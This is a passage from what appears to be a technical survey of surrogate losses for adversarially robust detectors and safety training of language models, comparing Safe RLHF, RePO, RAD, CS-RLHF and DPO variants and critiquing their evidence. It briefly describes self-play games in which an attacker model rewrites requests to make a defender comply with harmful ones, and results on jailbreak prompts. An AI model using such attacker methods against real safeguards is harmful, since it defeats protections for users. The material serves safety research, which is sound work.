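An adversarial error occurs when some allowed perturbation makes the margin zero or negative, so the worst-case loss on that input is at least φ(0). The adversarial error rate is therefore at most the expected worst-case loss divided by φ(0), for any detector and any data. This bound requires the true maximum of the loss over all allowed perturbations. In practice, the search may miss the worst one, and the training loss then underestimates the worst-case loss.

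### Scores that hover around zero

The calibration argument treated each input separately. This no longer works when an attacker can perturb the inputs, because the loss at one input then depends on the scores of its neighbors, and those scores also affect the loss at other inputs.

The standard counterexample comes from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022). *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version in which safe and unsafe inputs are equally common and have the same distribution inside a small ball. The attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball, so the best a detector can do is make the same decision everywhere, which gives an adversarial error rate of 50%.

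A detector could give the center of the ball a score of 0.001 and every other point a score of −0.001. The attacker can then make it wrong in every case by moving each safe input to the center, where the detector flags it, and each unsafe input away from the center, where the detector passes it. But the worst margin is −0.001, so the logistic loss is close to ln 2 (0.6931), the lowest possible value here. The table compares this detector with others using a rho-margin loss, which equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ = 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

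| Scores in the ball | Adversarial error | Worst-case logistic loss | Worst-case rho-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 50% | 0.8133 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 50% | 0.6944 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 at the center, −0.1 elsewhere | 100% | 0.7444 | 1 |
| 0.001 at the center, −0.001 elsewhere | 100% | 0.6936 | 1 |

From the second row to the last, the logistic loss falls while the adversarial error rate doubles. As the scores shrink further, the logistic loss approaches its minimum, but the error rate stays at 100%. The rho-margin loss ranks the detectors correctly.

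Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, had already found the underlying problem in linear models, proving that no convex loss is calibrated for their adversarial error. If the weights of a linear score have length 1, moving the input by ε changes the score by at most ε, so the adversarial loss is I(m ≤ ε), the ordinary indicator shifted to the right. A detector therefore has to keep its scores away from zero, but convex losses favor scores near zero when the two labels are about equally likely. In one illustration, an attacker could flip the classification of 10.4% of inputs after training with a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% after training with a shifted, nonconvex ramp loss. Without an attack, the hinge classifier made fewer errors than the ramp classifier.

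Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative result to generalized linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Their result also covers the worst-case convex losses that developers use in adversarial training.

### Which losses pass

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for unrestricted scores. They consider losses that are continuous, never negative and never increasing, and that approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case value to the minimum always drives the adversarial error rate to its minimum, whatever the data. They proved that this holds if and only if

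the lowest value of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) over all scores s is strictly less than φ(0).

The left side is the best conditional risk at even odds. For a convex loss, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is never below φ(0), so the hinge, logistic and exponential losses all fail, as do the smooth losses with a linear rate from the earlier section, which are also convex.

The ordinary sigmoid fails for a different reason. Its values at s and −s add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 at every score, including zero. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting the sigmoid to the right, to 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)) with τ above zero. With τ = 1, the average is 0.73 at zero and approaches 0.5 for large scores, so the shifted sigmoid passes.

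The proof uses a fixed attack that is the best possible against an optimal detector. If a detector's worst-case loss is near the minimum, the detector must do nearly as well as possible on the data altered by this attack, and no other attack can raise its loss by much. If the loss function passes the test, doing nearly as well as possible keeps nearly all scores on the attacked data at least some fixed distance from zero. Flipping one of those decisions with another attack would raise the loss by at least a fixed amount, and since no other attack can raise the loss by much, few such flips are possible.

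For the ρ-margin loss, a shorter argument also gives a rate. The loss is never below the indicator, so its worst-case value is at least the adversarial error rate. If a detector scores every input ρ or −ρ, its loss is always 0 or 1, so its worst-case loss equals its adversarial error rate. The lowest achievable values of the two are therefore equal as well. It follows that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess worst-case loss, as with the hinge loss when there is no attacker.

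*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* extends the linear rate to every loss that passes the test, with a factor of 2.62/(φ(0) − C), where C is the lowest conditional risk when the two classes are equally likely. For the shifted sigmoid, the factor is about 11.3 with τ = 1 and 5.4 with τ = 4. The 2.62 may be larger than necessary.

These losses are harder to train on. The rho-margin loss is flat for all negative margins, so it has no gradient on inputs whose classification the attacker has flipped. For the shifted sigmoid, a larger shift τ improves the guarantee but weakens the gradient. At a margin of −8, its slope is about 0.0001 with τ = 1 and about 0.000006 with τ = 4.

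However, the theorem doesn't require flat stretches. For example, suppose a loss equals 1 at a margin of zero, has a slope of −½ for negative margins and −1 between 0 and 1, and is 0 from a margin of 1 onwards. At a score of 1, the average loss is ½(0 + 1.5) = 0.75, which is below 1, so this loss meets the theorem's condition and still has a nonzero gradient on every mistake. It isn't convex, so even a linear model can have local minima.

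Frank and Niles-Weed's result also depends on unrestricted scores. Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibrated losses are consistent for linear models, but withdrew the statement in a corrected version of their paper after Awasthi and colleagues gave a counterexample. The rho-margin loss is continuous and consistent when scores are unrestricted, so Awasthi and colleagues' further conclusion, that no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions about the data, is too broad.

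Some of the disagreement is about scores of zero. Meunier and colleagues object that Bao's and Awasthi's groups count a zero score as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses are inconsistent even without an attacker, because the score that minimizes them is zero when both labels are equally likely. The objection doesn't apply to the counterexample above, because none of its scores is exactly zero.

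Zhong proved that, for most model classes, worst-case convex and sigmoid losses have no useful H-consistency bound in the adversarial setting, while the rho-margin loss does have one. Zhong also derived smooth losses for multi-class adversarial training. In every setting tested, these losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, a leading method, with and without an attack.

### Does the failure need ambiguous labels?

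The counterexample could be called contrived, because nothing distinguishes its safe inputs from its unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe inputs are more than 2ε apart, no point is within ε of both, so a perfect detector exists even under attack. The lowest worst-case loss is then zero, and the upper bound from the start of this section becomes a linear guarantee for convex losses too. With the logistic loss, the adversarial error rate is at most 1.44 times the worst-case loss.

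Even when every label is certain, a detector with near-minimal surrogate loss can have a high adversarial error rate if the attacker can move safe and unsafe inputs to the same point. Suppose half of all inputs are at x = 0 and certainly safe, and half are at x = 1 and certainly unsafe. A detector gives a score of −0.001 below x = 0.5 and 0.001 from there up, so it makes no errors without an attacker. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.6 can push every safe input past 0.5 and every unsafe one below it, which raises the error rate to 100%. Flagging every input would give an error rate of only 50%. Yet the detector's worst-case logistic loss is 0.6936, just 0.0005 above the minimum.

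Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, turned the reply into a theorem. For data spread continuously over the input space, a calibrated convex loss is consistent under attack if and only if the best adversarial rule is essentially unique. Two best rules count as the same if every rule between them is also a best rule. In the example, flagging everything and flagging nothing are both best rules, with an error rate of 50%, but the threshold at 0.5 lies between them and is always wrong. (The example has only two points, but spreading each group over a narrow range changes nothing.)

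An equivalent condition is that, under some strongest attack, almost no inputs are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Suppose safe and unsafe inputs follow two equally wide bell curves with different means. The strongest attack moves each curve toward the other by ε. When ε reaches half the distance between the means, the curves coincide and every attacked input is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Convex losses are consistent for any smaller ε, but not for this value or any larger one. If the curves instead have the same mean and different widths, convex losses are consistent for every ε. But Frank also cites a distribution where they fail for every ε above zero, even though the Bayes rule without an attack is unique.

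A rate also depends on the attacked data. If every attacked input is either at most 10% or at least 90% likely to be unsafe, the excess adversarial error is at most 7.1 times the excess logistic loss, compared with 2.2 times without an attacker. A developer can't confirm this condition from the original labels, because data with clear labels can become ambiguous under attack. It is still an open question which conditions on the original data would prevent that ambiguity.

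The reply is therefore reasonable for unnoticeable changes to a picture, which shouldn't affect whether it shows a cat or a dog. It is weaker for a chatbot, because someone planning a poisoning can reword the request until it matches a nurse's question.

### Letting the attacker look for real errors

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximizes the same surrogate loss that the defender minimizes, but the input with the highest loss may not be one the model gets wrong.

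Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one other class 9%, and the remaining eight 10% each. Another change gives the correct class 49% and one other class 51%. The cross-entropy losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker who maximizes the loss picks the first change, although only the second causes an error.

This problem can occur only with three or more classes. With two classes and a loss that strictly decreases as the margin grows, the highest loss always occurs at the smallest margin, so a perfect search for the highest loss finds an error whenever one exists.

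Their remedy is to give the attacker and defender different objectives, as in the proxy-Lagrangian. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the input change that maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score. It keeps the change with the largest difference, and the attack succeeds exactly when that difference is positive. The defender minimizes cross-entropy on the changed input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the underlying principle that the attacker should maximize a lower bound on the error and the defender should minimize an upper bound.

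If the search over perturbations is exact, the standard approach still bounds the adversarial error rate by the highest cross-entropy an allowed perturbation can produce, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they say it voids all guarantees. Their own version gives a bound that is never higher and often lower, because it evaluates the loss at the most damaging perturbation instead of the one with the highest loss.

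They tested their method, BETA, on CIFAR-10, allowing each color value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared it with standard adversarial training (PGD) and two variants, TRADES and MART. The table gives test accuracy without an attack and under APGD, a strong attack, for both the checkpoint that did best on validation data and the last one.

| Training method | No attack, best checkpoint | APGD, best checkpoint | APGD, last checkpoint |
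|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The three older methods lost about two points between the best checkpoint and the last, a decline known as robust overfitting, while BETA lost almost nothing. If a developer stops training at the right time, the methods are nearly equal under attack. BETA needs more computation because it runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes. The results come from one network architecture and one dataset, with no error ranges.

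Even the best network was wrong on more than half of the attacked images. A perfect detector probably exists under these small changes. If so, all of these networks were far from the minimum of their surrogate loss, too far for consistency to do much to bound the error rate.

The search for adversarial inputs can matter more than the choice of loss. Robey and colleagues also trained a network against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. At the last checkpoint, the network's accuracy was 94% against FGSM and 0% against APGD, a stronger attack. An error rate measured with one attack is only a lower bound on the adversarial error rate, so it can fall under a weak attack while the network fails completely against a stronger one.

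BETA's robustness estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine published models. The targeted version of APGD, an existing attack, came at least as close on all nine with the same number of steps.

### Games between language models

Recent work applies both kinds of game to language models, with one model rewriting requests and another answering them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a zero-sum game, where the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. It proves that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to any prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero reward, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

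*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In the paper's method, the attacker instead earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This directs the attacker toward the mistakes that matter, much as BETA's attacker looks for actual misclassifications. A judge model also rejects the attacker's rewrites if they change the meaning of the original request.

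The consistency theorems don't directly cover this setting because they assume that the attacker can move an input by at most a fixed distance. Here, the attacker can make any change that the judge accepts as preserving the meaning. Frank and Niles-Weed note that their proof extends to other sets of changes if certain existence and minimax theorems hold for those sets. For rewrites, the set also depends on the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects a successful attack as unfaithful, the defender gets no training signal from it.

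## Does lowering the training loss make language models less harmful?

Some training methods try to reduce a language model's violation rate by lowering the average score from a cost model. Others lower a loss on pairs of responses labeled with people's preferences. Both surrogates can improve while the violation rate gets worse, so a study's findings depend heavily on whether the researchers counted harmful responses or only measured something related.

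### Safe RLHF and the average cost

Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF in 2023. It trains the language model to earn a high reward for helpfulness while keeping its average cost under a limit. Many later methods build on it, including HC-RLHF, which trains the model toward the same goal.

The cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. People say which response is more harmful and also label each one as harmful or harmless. In the form given by Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, the loss on a pair has three logistic terms:

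ln(1 + exp(C₂ − C₁)) + ln(1 + exp(−s₁·C₁)) + ln(1 + exp(−s₂·C₂)).

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ the cost of the other. Each s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term rewards giving the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two are ordinary detector losses that set the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero.

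Safe RLHF then uses the Lagrangian method to train the language model to increase reward − λ·cost, where λ is the weight on the limit and changes during training. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two responses whose costs are −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Lowering the first cost from −10 to −16 improves the average as much as lowering the second from +5 to −1, although only the second change removes a violation. Because the average is already under the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

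The problem also occurred in an experiment. The starting model's average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost didn't make it any safer.

### Penalizing only the unsafe responses

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with its positive part, max(C, 0). The two responses in the example then count as 0 and 5, so the safe one can't offset the unsafe one. For each batch, RePO

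- trains on the reward alone for responses with a cost of zero or less,
- trains on (reward − λ·cost)/(1 + λ) for the rest, and
- raises λ in proportion to the average positive part, up to a cap.

In the experiment that started from a model under the average limit, RePO did reduce the number of unsafe responses.

The average positive part is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe response. A model that samples its words gives every possible response some probability, so the average never reaches zero, and λ tends to keep rising toward its cap. A positive average is a poor guide to the violation rate, because the positive part isn't a dominating surrogate. An average of 0.05 could come from 1% of responses having a cost of 5 or from half of them having a cost of 0.1. Adding a buffer to the cost before taking the positive part, as the tail constraints do, would give an upper bound on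 the rate.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains on preference pairs first for helpfulness and then for safety. They counted a response as safe if its cost was zero or less, and also asked GPT-4 to judge safety.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
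| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

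Safe RLHF brought the mean cost far below zero on both models, yet 9.4% of responses on Alpaca and 23.3% on Llama were still unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced these shares to 3.9% and 8.5%. On Alpaca, its mean cost was only slightly lower than Safe RLHF's, which suggests that most of the gain came from treating unsafe responses differently. On Llama, its mean cost was much lower than Safe RLHF's, so a heavier penalty on cost may explain part of the gain.

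GPT-4 also rated RePO the safest of the three methods, but it judged 28% and 31% of RePO's responses unsafe. These figures aren't directly comparable with the cost model's, because GPT-4 mostly judged responses to other prompts. The cost model also rates RePO leniently, because RePO was trained against it. On Alpaca, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 ranked them the other way round.

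Alpaca-7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.2-3B from 2024. Both are very small by current standards, and before safety training more than half of their responses were unsafe by either measure. Halving the violation rate of such a model is much easier than halving the rate of a commercial model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

A constraint can also apply to the whole distribution of costs. One distribution is stochastically smaller than another if, at every threshold, it has no more probability above the threshold than the other does. If a trained model's costs are stochastically smaller than those of the model it started from, its violation rate can't be higher, because a violation is a cost above zero.

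Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues built a method called RAD on this idea in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). RAD compares the two cost distributions at each quantile, such as the median or the 95th percentile. It adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the trained model's cost is lower and requires the total to be at least 10. Training uses a smoothed version of this total and the score-function method, which gives a response extra credit for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed.

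However, the total leaves out quantiles where the trained model is worse. Suppose every response of the starting model has a cost of 0, while the trained model has a cost of −12 on 90% of responses and +50 on the other 10%. The total is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint even though the violation rate rises from 0% to 10%. The trained model's mean cost is −5.8, so it would fail even Safe RLHF's constraint with a limit of −10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the total doesn't by itself establish dominance, but say that the omitted part typically approaches zero during training.

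Weighting the quantiles can close this gap. If only the worst 10% of quantiles count, which corresponds to CVaR, the model in the example fails the constraint.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, with seven sets of weights and ran each three times. After basic fine-tuning, 55% of its responses were safe according to their cost model, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare each RAD model with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD response less harmful and the share on which it judged it more harmful. The rest were ties.

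| Weights on the quantiles | Safe, by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| A single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the highest (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Rising, Wang's formula | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

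Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models are consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven did worse than Safe RLHF by the paper's own cost model. One of these two used equal weights, the version closest to plain dominance. The CVaR version did best, with 3% of responses unsafe versus 7% for Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. A developer choosing between those two models by average cost would therefore have picked the one with more violations.

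The HarmBench comparison is weaker evidence, because only the power weights lead by clearly more than the variation between runs. Also, GPT-4o-mini only chose the less harmful of two responses, so a model could win often while still answering many of the prompts harmfully.

### A bounded score and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, changed both the cost model and the penalty. Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, and its score runs from 0 to 1. The language model is trained to maximize

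average reward − λ·max(average cost − d, 0),

where d is the limit and λ stays fixed.

This looks like RePO, but here the cut-off at zero applies to the average cost instead of each response's cost. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the penalty would be zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average, not for each response. But the score is bounded, so, as with the sigmoid surrogate, the share of responses that score above 0.5 is at most twice the average score. If the average is 5%, the classifier flags at most 10% of responses.

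The fixed penalty also works better than the penalties Ramirez and colleagues criticized. In their cosine example, any weight above 1.73 gives the right answer if the penalty applies only to the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the exact optimum of this objective. If λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward, the optimum earns at least as much reward as the best model within the limit, and its average cost is at most d + ε. (If rewards can be negative, λ must be at least 2R/ε.) With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

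They replaced the cost model because they found that Safe RLHF's version reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. They also argue that its training is unsound, because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. If five harmless responses all start with a cost of zero, four comparisons push up the cost of the most harmful one with a total slope of 2, while its one label pushes it down with a slope of 0.5, so it ends up on the unsafe side. But in the loss that Peng and colleagues give, every comparison includes both responses' labels. The label then counts four times and also has a slope of 2, so the comparisons don't push the cost above zero. This calculation doesn't address the sensitivity to keywords.

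To test the result, they had Safe RLHF and their own model, CS-RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. The new classifier rated 786 of Safe RLHF's responses and 898 of CS-RLHF's as safe. Of the responses rated safe, human experts found 72 from Safe RLHF and 56 from CS-RLHF to be unsafe. The comparison doesn't include human verdicts on the responses the classifier rejected, so the number of violations could be from 72 to 286 for Safe RLHF and from 56 to 158 for CS-RLHF. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish that CS-RLHF had fewer violations.

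Two other human evaluations favor CS-RLHF more clearly. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, CS-RLHF correctly refused 191 harmful prompts, compared with 179 for Safe RLHF, and correctly answered 225 harmless ones, compared with 221. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times.

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. This is the most striking result, but it has the weakest support because the classifier used to judge the responses was also used to train CS-RLHF.

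### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Its data are prompts with two responses, one of which people preferred. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let δ₀ be the same difference for the starting model. The DPO loss on a pair is

ln(1 + exp(−β·(δ − δ₀))),

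where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

The formula comes from ordinary RLHF. The ideal RLHF model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), so δ − δ₀ = Δr/β for two responses whose rewards differ by Δr. Under the usual model of human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δr)). Substituting β·(δ − δ₀) for Δr gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities.

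DPO is therefore a detector problem in which the detector must identify which of two responses people prefer. Each response gets the score β·ln(probability/starting probability), and the margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A ranking error is a pair where the rejected response scores higher. The DPO loss is the logistic loss on this margin, so one would expect the logistic loss's calibration guarantee to carry over to DPO.

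*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proved that lowering the training loss does not make language models less harmful for certain smooth model classes. In such a class, there are always two responses, such as near-synonyms, whose scores differ by at most a tiny amount ε under every model. The class can still rank any given pair correctly, and it includes a model that gives every response the same score.

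Suppose ε is 0.001, the data contain only one such pair, and people always prefer the second response. A model that scores both responses equally gets every case wrong, because the definition counts a tie as choosing the first response. Its loss is 0.6931. The best model in the class gets every case right, but its loss is still at least 0.6926. An excess loss of 0.0005 can therefore accompany an excess ranking error of 100%. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no useful H-consistency bound holds for every distribution.

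This is a worst case, and Mohri and Zhong overstate it when they say the loss can go to zero while the ranking error stays high. As with any detector, the error rate is at most 1.44 times the average logistic loss, so it must go to zero if the loss does. In the example, even the best model's loss is close to 0.69. The result concerns models whose loss is near the lowest in their class, when that lowest loss is high.

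The result also doesn't apply if a model's scores can be multiplied by any constant, because some model would then give even near-synonyms very different scores. Mohri and Zhong prove that the DPO loss is consistent for a finite set of pairs if scores can be scaled this way and some model ranks every pair correctly. They apply both theorems to large language models, but no model class can satisfy the assumptions of both. Which theorem is more relevant depends on how large the scores can grow during training.

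### Requiring a margin

The guarantee is restored if every model in the class must separate the two scores in each pair by at least γ. For a pair whose preference probabilities differ by t, choosing the wrong order then adds at least γ·t to the expected logistic loss. Leaving aside the minimizability gaps, the excess ranking error is therefore at most the excess loss divided by γ, which is a linear rate.

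A continuous network can't generally meet this requirement. If its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt changes gradually, the difference between their scores has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin γ into the loss, which becomes ln(1 + exp(γ − m)), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Every misranked pair then has a loss of at least ln(1 + exp(γ)), so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by that number.

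A bigger γ can make the bound on the model's error rate worse. Suppose the model can separate two scores by at most 2, and it ranks every pair correctly by that full difference. The bound is then 18% with γ = 0, 33% with γ = 2 and 80% with γ = 10. Mohri and Zhong show that losses that grow faster on large errors reduce this problem. With a cubed hinge loss, the bounds for γ = 2 and γ = 10 would be 4% and 55%. But since γ = 0 also gives a valid bound, this part of the theory doesn't support their conclusion that a margin is necessary.

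The paper proposes SA-DPO, which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses, so near-synonyms need only a small margin. It compares SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, an existing method with a fixed margin, and reports the share of test pairs ranked correctly over five runs.

| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
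| Llama-3-8B, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are substantial on the most similar pairs, where the order often matters least, and small on the rest.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this gap to DPO enforcing a margin on synonyms, which SA-DPO relaxes. But standard DPO does not enforce a margin, so for any given model the SA-DPO loss is at least as high as the DPO loss. SA-DPO reached a lower loss by separating the synonyms more, with an average margin of about 6.3 compared with 1.7, the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

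### When the starting model strongly prefers the wrong response

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training. The preferred response may have started out much less likely than the rejected one, so DPO can rank the two correctly even though the model is still more likely to give the rejected response.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this case. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred response is a refusal whose reward is 0.5 higher than that of a harmful answer. The ideal RLHF model then has δ = δ₀ + 5. If the starting model is 400 times as likely to give the harmful answer as to refuse, δ₀ is about −6 and the ideal δ is about −1, so the ideal model is still 2.7 times as likely to give the harmful answer. At that point, the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, and the pair no longer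 counts as a ranking error.

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model says, the expected DPO loss is lowest when β·(δ − δ₀) = Δr, which is also the RLHF optimum, whatever the sign of δ. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same optimum only if δ₀ is greater than −Δr/β for every pair, but this is better understood as the condition for that shared optimum to favor the preferred response. They acknowledge that when it fails, RLHF also produces a model that favors the wrong response.

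They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to move the model out of this region. In the example, the factor that scales the gradient falls only from 0.50 to 0.35 by the time both responses are equally likely, which would slow training but not stop it. If every copy of the pair has the same label, DPO keeps increasing δ and eventually makes the refusal more likely.

The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a margin that is larger when the starting model gives both responses a low probability. If the margin is large enough, the optimum favors the preferred response in every pair. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational skill, compared with 28.9% with DPO and 30.0% with SimPO. The 90% interval for the 32.6% score is 30.7% to 35.0%.

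### From better rankings to fewer harmful responses

None of these DPO experiments counted harmful responses. Mohri and Zhong measured ranking accuracy and the quality of conversational answers, and a scoring model rated SA-DPO's answers higher than DPO's 58.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured only conversational quality. Getting from a better ranking to a lower violation rate would take two further steps, and each can fail.

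A preference pair covers only two of the responses a model might give, so the training loss can fall while the model becomes more harmful. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 40% of the time, gives harmful answer A 40% of the time and gives harmful answer B 20% of the time. The training data contain only the refusal, marked as preferred, and answer A. After training, the probabilities are 20%, 1% and 79%. The refusal was as likely as answer A and is now 20 times as likely, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, but the violation rate rises from 60% to 80%. Something like this can happen in practice. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues showing that DPO often gives even preferred responses a probability near zero.

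People may also prefer the harmful response if they are choosing the more helpful of two answers to a dangerous question. A model that ranks the pair as they did then becomes more likely to do harm.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, address this second problem with data that include a safety label for each response. They subtract a penalty c from the reward of every unsafe response and derive a family of losses whose optimum is the best model under this adjusted reward. One member of the family is SafeDPO, an earlier method. On a pair where the preferred response is safe and the other is unsafe, its loss is

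ln(1 + exp(c − β·(δ − δ₀))).

This is the DPO loss with a margin of c, much like Mohri and Zhong's, except that the margin depends on safety instead of meaning.

A very large c makes training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a moderate c, swap the two responses whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and drop pairs where both are unsafe. Their optimality proof covers the original data but not the swapped data.

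Unlike the studies of DPO, this study measured the share of responses that a cost model rated safe. It trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared its method with Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. Its method had the best combination of safety and helpfulness on both models.

Putting more emphasis on safety during training didn't always make the responses safer. On the smaller model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and penalties of 40 or more made the responses less helpful without making them more harmless. A separate setting controls how much extra weight the loss gives to pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The best value was 0.2, and at 0.6 and above, both helpfulness and the share of safe responses fell sharply.

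## Do the measured violations track the real ones?

Many of the violation counts in the previous section came from a cost model or from another language model acting as a judge, both of which make mistakes. GPT-4, for example, found far more violations among RePO's responses than the cost model did. Calibration can't correct these mistakes because it connects the surrogate to violations as labeled. A perfectly trained detector therefore reproduces any consistent mistake in its labels. If graders mark all harmful poems as safe, the detector learns to pass them, and testing it against labels from the same graders won't reveal the mistake.

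### From the real rate to the measured one

Let p be the real violation rate. Let d be the scorer's detection rate, the share of real violations that it flags, and let a be its false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that it flags. The measured violation rate is then

m = p·d + (1 − p)·a = a + p·(d − a).

Suppose a scorer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A model with a real violation rate of 10% has a measured rate of 13.5%, and one with a real rate of 8% has a measured rate of 11.8%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, but the safer model still has the lower measured rate. The same is true of any two models if the scorer's detection and false-alarm rates are the same for both, and the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

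A developer who knows d and a can also recover the real rate, as p = (m − a)/(d − a). For rare violations, this requires a very accurate value of a. With a real rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured rate is 1.09%, and nearly all the flagged outputs are safe. If the developer's value for a is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate of p is off by more than p itself.

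### Random mistakes in the labels

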